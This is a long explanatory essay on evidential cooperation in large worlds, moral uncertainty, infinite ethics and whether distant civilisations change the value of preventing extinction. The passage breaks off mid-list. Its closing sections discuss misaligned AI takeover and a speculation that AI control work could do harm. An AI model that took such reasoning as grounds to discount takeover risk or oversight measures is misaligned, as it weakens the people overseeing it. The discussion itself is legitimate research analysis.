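*Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, Brian Tomasik's essay on the Reducing Suffering site, explains when this problem has a solution. You can measure everything in the same units and take an ordinary average if you know what you value and are unsure only about the facts. This doesn't work when you are unsure which values are right, because the competing theories share no natural unit, and neither do the participants in an ECL compromise.

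Tomasik gives an example from quantum mechanics. Suppose our universe will split into 1,000 branches by tomorrow, and you can do 2 units of good today or 1 unit in every branch tomorrow. You think it equally likely that each branch matters as much as the universe it came from or only a thousandth as much. If you set the value of today's universe at 1, acting now is worth 2 and waiting is worth 500.5 on average. If you instead set the value of a single branch at 1, acting now is worth 1,001 on average and waiting is worth 1,000.

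Dai's question about the universe's computing capacity involves uncertainty about both facts and values. Someone with settled values could average over the possible answers to whether richer universes exist. But averaging over different views of how much extra computing capacity matters requires an arbitrary choice of scale. The forum post *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* warns that arguments of the form "B could be many times better than A" are biased towards switching to B, and more so the less you know. Correcting this requires looking directly at the cases where A does best and working out how much you would lose in them by choosing B.

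Some averages across moral views do not go wrong in this way. *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* defends a project that estimates how much different animals' welfare should count. It argues that the project's method avoids the problem, even though Tomasik is right about some other methods. Someone with a principled reason to hold our universe fixed could likewise defend a ratio of 80 or 90. Another participant in the 2018 discussion showed why a reason is needed, using the example of a theory that multiplies total welfare by an exponential function of the population. If you averaged this theory with others as it stands, it would eventually outweigh all of them, however little you believed it. Dai agreed that each theory should be put on its own scale before averaging.

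Tomasik prefers a moral parliament because it never needs to combine the scales. If 80 percent of the delegates care mainly about richer universes, they get 80 percent of the votes. This gives them a great deal of influence but does not multiply their weight a hundredfold.

### What our resources would sell for

Christiano's other argument was that if our descendants can trade acausally, they can give up resources here in exchange for influence over whichever universes they care about. The value to them of controlling our part of the universe would then depend on its market price, much as the value of an extra hour's work depends on the wage and not on whether you want what you produce.

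Suppose you value a unit of resources in a richer universe 100 times as much as a unit here, and you can trade 20 units here for one there. Each unit here is then worth five times as much to you as it would be without trade, so losing our resources to a misaligned AI would be five times as bad. Caring more about richer universes would give you more reason to protect this one. This is partly why Christiano expected both views to recommend much the same work in the near term.

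The prices would reflect what everyone with something to trade wants. Christiano thought this would make small universes even harder to dismiss, because a market contains a wider range of values than any one person's parliament. In the excerpt *How big is the cosmic endowment*, Bostrom estimates how much happiness the future could hold. One reader concluded that, because of acausal trade and ECL, how much we should care about the long-term future isn't closely related to that figure.

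Dai did not accept acausal trade as the starting point. It seemed to Dai not much more likely to work than escaping from a simulation or other routes to richer universes, and most altruists had not considered any of these routes. Dai was comparing richer universes with the ordinary goal of creating worthwhile lives in our own. Without a market, someone who values richer universes 100 times as much can't exchange resources here for resources there, and Christiano's argument gives that person no reason to change the ratio. But they would need another way to reach those universes, which Christiano thought looked much harder.

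### When the totals are infinite

These ratios assume that each universe contains a finite amount of value. In an infinite world, totals are nearly useless for comparing options, even though distant value would seem infinitely more important than anything here. One problem, which already arose for the evidentialist's wager, is that infinitely many large benefits and infinitely many small ones add up to the same infinity. *On infinite ethics* (Carlsmith, 2022) shows that there may not even be a definite total. If infinitely many people have a welfare of +2 and infinitely many have −1, the total depends on the order in which you count them. Counting one of each in turn gives positive infinity, and counting three unhappy people for every happy one gives negative infinity.

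If your effects are finite, you could ignore the world's total value and count only the difference you make. Evidentialists can't do this in an infinite world, because each of their choices is evidence about infinitely many similar choices. As Carlsmith points out, giving $5,000 to save a life instead of spending it on a family holiday would save infinitely many lives and give up infinitely many holidays. People who want to prevent catastrophe for the sake of a vast future face a related difficulty. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) note that if the future contains infinite value, many theories that support longtermism seem to imply that no available action is better than any other.

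No theory of infinite worlds can hold both that a world is better if it is better for some people and worse for nobody, and that it doesn't matter who has which life. Suppose every fourth person in an infinite line is happy in one world, and every second person is happy in another world with the same people. The second world is better for infinitely many people and worse for nobody, so by the first principle it is better. But you can match the happy people in the two worlds one to one, and the unhappy people too, so by the second principle the worlds are equally good. Several theories avoid the contradiction by dropping one of the principles, and they have different implications for distant value.

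**Expansionism** compares what happens in larger and larger regions of space and time, as in the infinite version of the evidentialist's wager. A benefit that recurs throughout space eventually outweighs any finite benefit on one planet. But if two policies both recur, the better one does more good per unit of volume, and its advantage can be ordinary in size. Carlsmith objects that expansionism would justify adding any finite number of hellish planets in order to pull an infinite line of utopian ones an inch closer together. Expansionism also can't compare universes whose locations don't match up, such as those with different numbers of dimensions, so it is poorly suited to comparing our universe with the very different ones that interest Dai.

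**Simplicity weighting** gives each person or place a weight that depends on the length of the shortest computer program that can pick it out. It is closely related to UDASSA, a theory that uses the same weights as the probabilities of being each particular observer. The weights add up to no more than 1, even over infinitely many places, so a universe does not get more weight from size alone. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so a universe that takes ten fewer bits to specify gets 1,024 times as much. A small, simple universe could therefore matter more than a vast, complicated one, which fits Christiano's side of the dispute better than Dai's.

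Carlsmith illustrates a drawback of this approach with an infinite row of numbered rooms, weighted ¼, ¼, ⅛, ⅛, 1/16 and so on. One happy person in each of the first four rooms adds ¾ to the total, while one equally unhappy person in each of the infinitely many other rooms subtracts only ¼ altogether. The weights also depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language, and the total can still be infinite if welfare rises fast enough along the row. Karnofsky, who considers UDASSA the best contender, grants that it is arbitrary and unappealing.

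**Hyperreal numbers** include infinite numbers that behave much like ordinary ones. In *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), Toby Ord uses them to give infinite sums more precise values. If ω is the value of 1 + 1 + 1 + … without end, then 2 + 2 + 2 + … is worth 2ω, and 0 + 1 + 1 + … is worth ω − 1. A policy that does 2 units of good in each of infinitely many places is therefore twice as good as one that does 1 unit in each, and saving a single life still changes the total. The total also depends on how densely the benefits are spread. If the places are numbered and only those with square numbers (1, 4, 9, …) gain 1 unit each, the total is about √ω, which is infinite but an infinitely small fraction of ω.

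Building the hyperreals requires an ultrafilter, a rule for which infinite sets of positions count as large, and many rules would work. The choice makes no difference for most well-behaved sums, but 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is an infinite positive number under some ultrafilters and an infinite negative number under others. Ord therefore accepts only the claims that hold under all of them. This restores agreement, but it ranks infinite sequences the same way as checking which running total eventually stays ahead. In space, the method also needs a starting point for counting, which physics doesn't provide. Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (2026) mentions the problem of choosing an ultrafilter and reports that Elias Schmied nevertheless considers the proposal a real philosophical advance.

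An infinite world therefore gives acausal research an infinite advantage only over work whose benefits stay in one place, and for an evidentialist hardly any work is like that. If infinitely many civilisations resemble ours closely enough for our acausal research to be evidence of theirs, our safety research is presumably evidence of theirs too. Under expansionism or the hyperreals, we are then back to comparing how much good each kind of work does per civilisation. Simplicity weighting never made the gap infinite.

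### The published estimates

Some people who take ECL seriously have estimated this value numerically. Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* gives the most explicit calculation. It considers attempts to make AI systems, including misaligned ones, treat other civilisations better, for instance by avoiding spiteful values or an unwillingness to compromise, and calculates how much more we should value this work if we accept ECL than if we don't.

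In Finnveden's model, we can either benefit our own universe-wide values by x units or benefit the values of a random civilisation by 1 unit. Other civilisations' values partly overlap with ours, by f on average, so even without ECL the 1-unit benefit is worth f to us, and we should help the other civilisation whenever x is less than f.

ECL adds the evidence that our choice provides about others. Let a be our average influence on other civilisations, weighted by how far they share our values, and let b be the average weighted by how far they don't. If we serve ourselves, civilisations that share our values tend to serve those values too. If we help a random civilisation, all the civilisations we influence tend to do the same, including those that would otherwise have worked for values we don't share. The value of helping then rises by a factor of

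1 + ((1 − f)/f) × (b/a).

Finnveden guesses there is a one in three chance that our considered values are simple, in which case a third of evolved civilisations with universe-wide values share them. If our values are complex instead, we value benefits to such civilisations at 10 percent of benefits to ourselves. That makes f about 18 percent. Finnveden also guesses that our influence on civilisations with different values is a third as strong, so b/a is ⅓. The factor is then about 2.5, which raises the worth of a benefit to a random civilisation from about 18 percent to about 45 percent of the same benefit to our own values.

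Finnveden calls these inputs terrible and expects more thought to lead to a factor between 1.5 and 10. If b/a stayed the same, a factor of 10 would require an overlap below 4 percent. If b were zero, the factor would be 1 and ECL would add nothing. Finnveden cites an argument for betting on stronger correlations, but a reader objected that it supports only correlations with agents who are not exact copies of us. Such agents could still share our values, so the argument might raise a as much as b. Cooperating with distant misaligned AIs as well would at most double the value of this work, because Finnveden expects them to control no more civilisations than evolved species do and finds the case for cooperating with them weaker.

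The number of civilisations doesn't appear in the formula, and civilisations that we can't influence or that care only about what happens near them also drop out. A factor of 2.5 multiplies whatever the work was worth before. If, without ECL, making AI considerate towards distant civilisations was worth 2 percent as much as alignment, it would be worth 5 percent as much with ECL.

Oesterheld's estimate is about adopting ECL as a general policy. If everyone in a situation like yours started to act on ECL, whatever their values, Oesterheld thinks your values would benefit as much as if nobody did but those who share your values had 1.5 to 5 times their previous resources. This large gain depends on acting on ECL correctly. Someone who would act on it anyway, or whose AI systems would work it out later, gains much less from research on it now.

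Only Christiano's estimate compares ECL with alignment directly. He guessed that working out what ECL recommends, and building an AI to match, might be 20 percent as good as building an aligned AI, with a reasonable chance that the true figure is close to zero or to 100 percent. He also guessed that the problem might be 20 percent as tractable. Multiplying the two gives 4 percent, and his overall guess was 5 to 10 percent. To explain what this meant, he compared an angel who reveals all the answers relevant to ECL with one who reveals all the answers relevant to alignment. He later said that both 20 percent figures seemed too low. If both were 40 percent, their product would be 16 percent.

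The research organisation Forethought takes a more optimistic view. Its *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* considers outcomes that many people value but each would rather others paid for. It describes ECL as plausibly a "very strong mechanism" for funding them.

### Why the estimates are so modest

The published factors are much smaller than the trillions someone might expect if almost all value lies beyond our causal reach, mainly because they compare options that would both have effects throughout a large world. An angel giving us the alignment answers would also be good news about other civilisations, if our getting those answers is evidence that they get them too. And people who already care somewhat about distant civilisations' values, as assumed in Finnveden's f, have less to gain from an additional reason to help them.

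The estimates come from a few people who were already interested in ECL, and none is based on measurement. They also leave out most of what Dai was worried about. Finnveden's model covers civilisations in much the same position as ours, which excludes universes with vastly greater computing power. Christiano's percentages are about ECL and don't cover escaping from simulations. So the estimates don't refute the claim that richer universes could be worth far more than ours.

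That claim would have large practical consequences if the hundredfold ratio survived the two-envelope problem. If influencing richer universes were 100 times as important as alignment, research on it would be the better use of a year even if it were only 2 percent as tractable. If the ratio is 5, as in Christiano's example, the research would have to be more than 20 percent as tractable. Christiano first guessed 20 percent for ECL, which doesn't require anyone to find a way out of a simulation.

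## Do we know enough about distant agents to act on their behalf?

Finnveden's estimate of how much ECL adds relies on a guess that we influence civilisations with different values about a third as strongly as we influence those that share ours. Finnveden felt "pretty clueless" about that number. If the true ratio is close to zero, ECL recommends what we would have done anyway. Some critics accept the theory but think it gives humans no usable advice, because we know too little about who is correlated with us and what they want.

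Jim Buhler makes this case in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, written in 2023. Buhler is fully convinced that humans should, in theory, practise ECL. For it to change what someone works on, though, three things have to be true:

1. A non-trivial number of the agents correlated with that person have different values.
2. The person can find out what those values are and how common each one is, or at least work out some useful rules of thumb.
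3. The person knows which actions would serve the resulting compromise better than pursuing their own goals would.

Buhler concentrates on the second condition. Until someone shows that we can meet it, we should presume that carrying on as before best serves the compromise. Buhler calls this presumption the "no-big-deal prior".

### Shared origins and shared values

Buhler rejects an assumption found in Oesterheld's work, that correlated agents are a fair sample of everyone who practises ECL. Relying on it would be the easiest way to learn what correlated agents want. But to be correlated, agents must not only agree about decision theory but also process information similarly enough, and have seen similar enough evidence, to reach the same view of whether they are correlated. Buhler doubts that even one person on two different days would reliably pass this test. On an ambitious day, Buhler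 would work through the conditions for correlation and calculate whether to cooperate, but on another day would assume there was no correlation without checking, and defect.

Where correlation does occur, Buhler expects it to come from a shared origin, such as similar genes, experiences or mental architecture. Similarly, when two animals look and behave exactly alike, the cause is usually common ancestry and much more rarely convergent evolution. Suppose Alice plays a prisoner's dilemma after lunch, either against herself before lunch or against a superrational stranger from elsewhere in the multiverse. Most people would bet that her choice is more likely to match her earlier self's than the stranger's. But whatever makes two minds reason alike probably also shapes what they value, so the agents most correlated with Alice will tend to want what she wants, and she gains nothing from compromising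 with them.

This comparison is between two individuals, but the condition for helping, bD > cS, depends on total influence. Suppose that your helping makes each near-copy of you 50 percentage points more likely to help, and each stranger with different values only 0.001 points more likely. If helping gives others three units for every unit you give up, it is still worthwhile as long as the strangers outnumber the near-copies by more than about 17,000 to one. In a large world, they may well, because a near-copy of you requires much of Earth's history to repeat, while a stranger requires only intelligent life. (If many-worlds is true, near-copies are much more common, since nearby branches contain many of them.) But if correlation is as fragile as Buhler believes, a stranger's correlation with you could be trillions of times weaker. Nobody has a good estimate of how rare near-copies are or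 how weak a stranger's correlation is.

Buhler accepts that the gains might be large even if very few correlated agents have different values, as long as there are enough agents in total. But adding agents in the same proportions multiplies the losses as well as the gains. When D is a tiny fraction of S, a favour is worth doing only if the sacrifice is tiny compared with the benefit.

Buhler also considers two fallback positions. The first is that the correlated agents who don't share our values are at least typical of cooperators in general. Buhler replies that they must have become correlated with us by one of a few narrow routes, and that it would be surprising if agents of every kind were equally likely to take them. The second is that we could trace those routes and predict the values each produces. That would require simulations accurate enough to follow the effects of tiny accidents,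 and Alice would learn about her own correlated agents but hardly anything about yours.

But a shared origin doesn't guarantee shared values. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden gives the example of people who want to improve the long-term future, some of whom mainly want it to contain many good things and others little suffering. Both groups have thought about ECL in much the same way, so they are plausibly correlated, and each knows what the other wants. Finnveden concludes that they should take high-leverage opportunities to help each other, and should choose their work somewhat less by their values and more by comparative advantage. These groups come closer to meeting Buhler's conditions than any alien civilisation does, but they also need ECL less, because they can meet and make a deal.

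### Does influence follow values?

Buhler now considers the 2023 essay superseded by DiGiovanni's, whose objection would apply even if we knew exactly what every distant agent wanted. DiGiovanni sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. D is then small compared with S, and your own value system loses more from the favours you do for other value systems than it gains in return. DiGiovanni therefore thinks ECL may be unable to guide humans and early AI systems, and probably superintelligences too.

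The Center on Long-Term Risk dates this essay to December 2025, but it is older. Buhler cites it as written in 2023 and published in 2024, and DiGiovanni said when introducing it on a forum that it was written "a while back" and basically held up. DiGiovanni also commented on a draft of Buhler's essay, so the two objections are not independent.

Finnveden gives arguments for and against treating your decisions as equally good evidence about people who share your values and people who don't. The case for caring about other people's values is almost identical whatever values you start with, so your response to it should be about equally good evidence of how both groups respond. But most of what you know about how people respond to such arguments comes from watching them. Your own decision may add evidence mainly about people who are especially like you, and sharing your values may be part of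 being like you. Averaging over this uncertainty, Finnveden guesses that a person's decisions are at least 10 percent as much evidence about people with different values as about people with the same ones.

At 10 percent, and with both groups equally common, helping is worthwhile only if others gain more than ten times what you give up, so the favour that gave three units for one is no longer worthwhile. At 1 percent, others would have to gain more than a hundred times what you give up. Finnveden's guess is therefore enough to make ECL relevant, but its lower end doesn't justify large sacrifices. The guess is also based on intuition, and someone who accepts DiGiovanni's model has little reason to share it.

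### Correlations that nobody can check

More evidence might not settle this disagreement. Under EDT, the correlation between your choice and another agent's depends on your beliefs. It is how much more likely you think the other agent is to help if you help than if you don't. You make only one choice, so you can test at most one of those two predictions, and you can't test either if the agent is beyond your causal reach.

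Two AI systems, A and B, might be able to read each other's code but not calculate what it will do. Suppose A is considering a commitment that might lead to cooperation. Using rules of thumb that have worked well for predicting other programs, A predicts that B would react badly, so it drops the idea. B's own rules of thumb predict that B would have reciprocated. Because A never makes the commitment, neither system finds out which prediction was wrong. They could go on missing such opportunities while getting better at predicting everything that does happen. Talking might not help, since each would interpret the other's messages by the same untested rules. An occasional random choice would give them some feedback but could also disrupt cooperation that was already working.

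Very capable minds might converge on similar rules anyway, because some methods of prediction work better than others. People estimating their influence on other galaxies can't count on converging. Buhler and Finnveden could calculate different ratios of D to S without either making a mistake, and EDT allows each to act on their own ratio. Research can do little to bring the two ratios together. Another year of work might make an estimate more coherent, but researchers still couldn't check it against the behaviour of even one distant agent.

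### What counts as helping?

Agents who are correlated, and know each other's values, may still disagree about which of their options is the cooperative one. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* treats this as a real challenge to ECL, since agents may have quite different ideas of what it means to do nothing. Suppose a distant agent has a dollar and three options:

- give up the dollar, so that you receive $10
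- keep the dollar and let you have $1 at no cost to itself
- keep the dollar and leave you with nothing

If the agent regards the last option as doing nothing, but you regard the middle one that way, the agent will see the middle option as a favour and you won't. The two of you then have no agreed starting point for judging how much each should do for the other.

Proponents reply that all agents could settle on the general commitment mentioned earlier, to serve the combined values of everyone who practises ECL. For this to work, many different kinds of agent must find the commitment natural, be able to make it, and be in reasonably similar situations when they consider it. The first assumption is somewhat plausible because the commitment doesn't mention any particular values or options. The second is doubtful for humans, who often make resolutions and then drop them.

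If the assumptions hold, the commitment solves the problem of unlike options, but it doesn't improve the ratio of D to S. If agents with other values are unlikely to match your choices in general, they are also unlikely to match your commitment. Anyone who makes the commitment must also find out what the combined values are before acting on them, which is Buhler's second condition again.

They must also work out whose values to include. Suppose Alice's choice influences Bob's, Bob's influences Charlie's, and Charlie's influences Alice's. If Alice helps Bob, whom she influences, that is evidence that Bob helps Charlie, which doesn't benefit her. If she instead helps Charlie, who influences her, that is evidence that Bob helps Alice, who influences him. So Alice should help Charlie, and to see this she needs to know who influences her as well as whom she influences.

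Proponents would leave such details to the future and, for now, limit themselves to broadly cooperative acts that set back our own goals only slightly. This reply best satisfies the cooperation condition because it keeps c small. If our loss from an act is a hundredth of what others gain, D only has to be slightly more than 1 percent of S.

An example from Finnveden shows how rough knowledge could be enough. Suppose ten times as many agents share your view of suffering as share your vision of a good future, but they are on average half as correlated with you. Taking them into account makes reducing suffering five times as valuable relative to pursuing your vision. Reducing suffering could still gain relative value if both numbers were far off. But if those agents were twenty times less correlated with you, its relative value would halve.

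Buhler doubts that such easy opportunities exist. There are many more ways to promote something irrelevant than to promote what distant agents want, so someone with only a crude picture of their values is more likely to waste effort than to gain from acting on it. This objection is weak if the act takes almost no effort. A more serious worry is that b could be negative, meaning the act would harm the agents it was meant to help. Buhler quotes Carlsmith, who strongly suspects that trying to influence distant aliens with as little knowledge as we have now will later seem badly mistaken, even if EDT or something like it proves correct.

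### Is acausal work more clueless than other work?

Cluelessness means being unable to say, even in expectation, whether an act does more good than harm overall. In a large world, our choices may be evidence about what happens to beings we have never thought of, and those effects could be good or bad and of any size. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* answers that this problem also arises outside ECL. If acausal influence is real, work on AI safety or animal welfare also has unpredictable distant effects, whether or not we take ECL into account.

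If the world is large and acausal influence is real, we have no idea what to do. If not, we have some idea, so we might as well act as though the world is small. This wager on not being clueless would favour preventing catastrophe over acausal research. Proponents of ECL are uncomfortable with it because anyone who always reasoned this way would have to make many more such wagers, and might have to ignore the far future too, along with most of Bostrom's case for preventing extinction.

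The wager also conflicts with the usual way of weighing probabilities. A commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, a copy of the same list on another forum, gives the example of someone who is 90 percent sure that there is no acausal influence, in which case some act is worth 10²⁰ units. If there is acausal influence, they can say only that the act's value is between −5 × 10⁵⁰ and 10⁵¹. On the common scale used in the evidentialist's wager, the overall value is between about −5 × 10⁴⁹ and 10⁵⁰, and the 10²⁰ units make almost no difference. So even a modest credence in acausal influence could make us clueless about work that has nothing to do with distant agents.

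The commenter adds that insisting on exact probabilities would not restore the ordinary answer. The acausal part would then dominate the total unless it came out at almost exactly zero, which would be suspicious.

### The debate about unawareness

DiGiovanni has since developed a broader argument in a series of essays, *The Challenge of Unawareness for Impartial Altruist Action Guidance*. We have only a rough idea of many possible consequences of our actions, and we haven't thought of others at all. According to *CFP*, the EA Forum's call for entries to a competition for critiques of the argument, this leaves the impartial altruist "with no justified verdict on which action does more good". The argument applies to AI safety as much as to acausal research.

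DiGiovanni represents the value of an act as a range. Suppose all we can say about a safety grant is that its value, compared with doing nothing, is between −40 and 60. If the grant and doing nothing were exactly equal, one extra unit of benefit would make the grant the better choice. With this range, an extra unit only moves the bounds to −39 and 61, and we still can't say whether the grant does more good than harm. Everyday decisions, such as whether to eat a sandwich, also involve a range, but it is narrow because we have enough knowledge and experience of sandwiches to be confident that the next one won't kill us.

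People who try to improve the whole future have a worse record, because they keep finding reasons to think they may have been doing harm. For example, early warnings about AI may have encouraged people to found AI companies. Acausal considerations can also change whether work to prevent catastrophe looks harmful. Someone who cares only about suffering might see preventing extinction as harmful, yet on some views of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), it would reduce suffering overall.

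Critics reply that we can't know how much we are missing about sandwiches either, and that good forecasters beat chance on geopolitical questions without understanding every mechanism. DiGiovanni answers that the difference is a matter of degree, but large. Forecasts about wars don't depend on how a new kind of intelligence develops or on what happens in other universes.

The Cluelessness Critiques Competition received 76 essays, and EA Forum readers discussed a selection during *Cluelessness Critiques Week* in August 2026. According to *Results Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, the judges withheld a special prize of up to $50,000 because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their decision is weak evidence that the argument is sound. But the winning essays suggest ways to choose between acts whose value we can't determine.

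The first-place essay argued that we can rule out some acts even if we can't rank the rest. Suppose that campaigning for a pause in AI development is worth 10 on one set of assumptions and −10 on another, while working at a relatively responsible AI company is worth −10 on the first set and 10 on the second. A third option is worth −1 on both. Tossing a coin to choose between the first two options has an expected value of 0 on either set, so it is better than the third option on both. One judge liked the argument but thought it gave little support to the options it didn't rule out, since an act can be best on one set of assumptions and terrible on another. The argument probably wouldn't rule out safety research or acausal research, because each is best on some assumptions.

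Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed that preferences between acts should come in degrees. One of Vinding's formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The safety grant has a midpoint of 10 and a half-width of 50, so it beats doing nothing by 0.2. If the value of an acausal project lies between −4,000 and 4,100, its midpoint is higher, at 50, but it beats doing nothing by only about 0.01. It also beats the safety grant by about 0.01, so the formula only slightly favours the acausal project. If we counted the safety grant's own distant effects, its range would widen too. One judge doubted that we could draw the boundaries of such ranges sharply enough to use the formula at all.

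The other essay in second place defended a form of bracketing, the idea that we should base decisions on the consequences we aren't clueless about. This generalizes something like the wager on not being clueless. In the essay's version, you ask whether an act is better or worse for each person, set aside everyone for whom you can't tell, and decide by the effects on the rest. Preventing an AI takeover is plausibly better for most people alive today, but it is hard to identify any distant agent for whom a year of acausal research is clearly better.

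Bracketing would therefore favour preventing catastrophe if we could set aside everyone in the far future. One judge doubted that we can, because even a donation to a malaria charity seems to help some people in the far future and harm others, and we can't tell which effect is larger. Someone who gives separate weight to people alive now can avoid that difficulty and still have a reason to do safety work, but acausal research has no comparable group of beneficiaries.

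## Does counting distant value make preventing catastrophe here less important?

Bostrom's argument for preventing extinction assumes that if humanity dies out, the reachable universe goes to waste. That assumption is doubtful if other civilisations exist, because some may be close enough to settle the space we would have used, and ECL gives us a reason to care whether they get what they want. But if our choices are evidence about choices elsewhere, an effort to survive here is also evidence that survival is more likely in many other places.

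### If others took our place

Finnveden estimates how much replacement by others could reduce the value of preventing extinction from causes other than AI, such as a pandemic. If humanity went extinct, aliens would never reach about a third of the space that humanity could have reached before them. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth and settle that third. Finnveden finds this fairly likely, because intelligence has increased quickly in recent evolution compared with the time Earth has left. If the chance that it doesn't happen is one in three, the expected share of the space that stays empty is ⅓ × ⅓, or about a tenth.

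Someone who valued alien and human aims equally would therefore lose only about a tenth of the future's value if humanity died out. For them, preventing extinction would be about a tenth as important as for someone who gave alien aims no weight. More generally, if s is the share of space that would stay empty and w is the weight we give to the aims of whoever fills the rest, extinction loses a fraction

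1 − w(1 − s)

of the value of our future.

| Weight on others' aims (w) | Loss if intelligence never re-evolves here (s = ⅓) | Loss if there is a two in three chance that it does (s = 1/9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| 18 percent | 88 percent | 84 percent |
| 45 percent | 70 percent | 60 percent |
| 50 percent | 67 percent | 56 percent |
| 100 percent | 33 percent | 11 percent |

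Finnveden would be surprised if ECL justified giving random aliens more than half the weight we give ourselves, since their decisions are probably less correlated with ours than those of civilisations that share our values. Extinction would then lose at least half the value even if aliens were certain to take all the space. Finnveden's rough guesses in the previous estimate were weights of 18 percent without ECL and 45 percent with it. Raising the weight from 18 to 45 percent lowers the value of preventing extinction from 84 to 60 percent of the full amount, a cut of less than a third.

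The calculation also assumes that value grows in proportion to the space a civilisation controls. It is much less persuasive to people whose main concern is the eight billion who would die.

Finnveden argues that we could gain from caring less about our own extinction, because if we shift some effort from preventing it to making space settlement go well, distant aliens probably do the same. Suppose one such civilisation lowers its risk of AI takeover by 0.1 percentage points and raises its risk of extinction from other causes by 0.1001 points. Its total risk is slightly higher, but in one case in a thousand it leaves empty space where a misaligned AI would otherwise have spread, which benefits us if its neighbours share our values.

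### Is our existence neutral?

Maxime Riché (2025) reaches a more radical conclusion in a series of posts about the "existence neutrality hypothesis", which holds that little value would be lost if humanity never spread into space, because other civilisations would take most of the same resources and use them about as well. Riché's *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* draws on published models of how civilisations appear and spread. Its 84 percent figure comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, which simulates civilisations that expand at close to the speed of light. Finnveden's earlier work gives a more conservative 64 percent.

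These figures depend on decision theory. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely:

- Civilisations are rare. Humanity would get 10 units of resources, and nobody else would ever use them.
- Civilisations are ten times as common. Humanity would get 5 units, and others would recover 80 percent of them if we died out.

A causal decision theorist weights the hypotheses by what one civilisation has at stake, 10 on the first and 5 on the second, and expects others to recover 27 percent. An evidential decision theorist also counts exact copies of themselves who make the same choice. If copies are ten times as common on the second hypothesis, the weights become 10 and 50, and the expected recovery rises to 67 percent. The effect is limited because our copies also see no aliens, and few civilisations in a very crowded universe would see none. Still, the change in weights explains why Riché finds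 replacement mostly irrelevant under strict CDT and very important under even a minimal form of EDT.

The estimates could be too low, since they leave out the chance that intelligence re-evolves on Earth, which could have another one or two billion habitable years. They could also be too high, because resources decay in the time before anyone else arrives to use them.

*Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* multiplies the 84 percent by a guess that other civilisations produce 90 percent as much value from the same resources. It concludes that the hypothesis is "75% correct", which leaves preventing extinction with about a quarter of its value. Riché and Finnveden roughly agree about how much space others would fill, and disagree mostly about how much weight to give alien aims. With Riché's 84 percent and a weight of one half, preventing extinction would keep 58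 percent of its value.

Riché's guess of 90 percent is the weakest part of the argument. It relies largely on our knowing so little about what any civilisation will do with its resources that our estimates for humans and aliens come out nearly the same. But not knowing which of two futures is better doesn't make them equally good. We can also improve the human future, whereas we have no direct way to improve what aliens would do in our absence. If there is a lot of room for improvement, our survival could be worth much more than we would estimate from the average.

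Even if Riché is right, the practical result is to shift effort from one kind of catastrophe prevention to another. Suppose that if humanity spreads into space, its AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and that the future is worth 1 if it is aligned and 0 if it is not. Survival is then worth 0.5 on average. If aliens would recover 75 percent of that value after human extinction, extinction is worth 0.375.

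| | Without replacement | With 75 percent recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cutting extinction risk by one percentage point | 0.005 | 0.00125 |
| Gain from making aligned AI one point more likely, given survival | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Alignment compared with preventing extinction | 2 times as good | 8 times as good |

On this argument, AI takeover becomes much worse than extinction, because a misaligned AI would occupy space that aliens might have used well. By Riché's count, Open Philanthropy gave 4 percent of its 2024 grant money to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and about 18 percent to risks from advanced AI. Following the argument would mean moving money from biosecurity to AI risk, which already receives more.

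Riché also speculates that some AI safety work could do harm. If such work mainly helps a civilisation survive despite being bad at alignment, it could raise the chance that a misaligned AI eventually spreads through space. Riché's possible example is AI control, which tries to limit the damage an untrusted system can do. Concluding that this work is harmful requires confidence that aliens would do better than we would, and nobody has evidence for that.

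### Many civilisations making the same effort

Correlation makes preventing catastrophe here more important, because our effort to prevent it is evidence of similar efforts elsewhere. An altruist who ignores this greatly underestimates the stakes.

It doesn't follow that preventing catastrophe should get a larger share of an altruist's budget. Let v be the good that a project does in one civilisation, and n the expected number of similar projects that our choice indicates, including our own. Project A is better than project B when

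n(A) × v(A) > n(B) × v(B).

If n is the same for both kinds of work, it cancels, as it did in the earlier comparison between a safety project and an acausal one. If a safety project does five times as much good per civilisation, the acausal project needs more than five times as many counterparts to do more good in total. It seems more likely that the safety project has more counterparts, because any civilisation that builds advanced technology may have to worry about destroying itself, whereas only those that have thought of something like ECL can choose to study it. But no one has estimated n for either kind of work.

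Who benefits can also change the ranking. A civilisation that saves itself will pursue its own values, so its survival matters to us only to the extent that we share them. If the average overlap is 18 percent, 10,000 rescued civilisations are worth about as much to us as 1,800 that share our values completely. Work that benefits many value systems is discounted less for this reason, and Finnveden's factor of 1.5 to 10 reflects that difference.

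Nearby civilisations complicate the comparison further. Suppose several civilisations could each fill the same region of space, their chances of survival are independent, and we don't mind which of them fills it. The table shows the chance that at least one survives.

| Each one's chance of survival | Two civilisations | Ten civilisations |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 64 percent | 99.4 percent |
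| 50 percent | 75 percent | 99.9 percent |
| 60 percent | 84 percent | 99.99 percent |

If ten civilisations could settle a region, even a joint effort to survive adds almost nothing to the chance that one of them does. With only two, their joint choices matter a great deal. If each cares less about extinction because it expects the other to settle the region, the chance that the region stays empty rises from 25 to 36 percent. An evidential decision theorist therefore can't treat the neighbours' survival as fixed when deciding how hard to work on our own survival.

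Riché avoids this problem by modelling our choices as uncorrelated with those of civilisations in the same reachable region. In a forum comment, Riché accepts that under EDT our efforts have enormous evidential value even if we go extinct, but guesses that including this would add a lot of complexity without changing the conclusions much. That guess is plausible if the region is crowded, but much less so if we have only one or two neighbours.

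### Does ECL make AI takeover less bad?

A misaligned AI that took over would pursue some values, even if they weren't ours. Distant AIs might share those values, and if our decisions were correlated with theirs, ECL could give us a reason to be slightly less opposed to the takeover. Finnveden expects this to reduce the value of alignment work by less than half, for several reasons:

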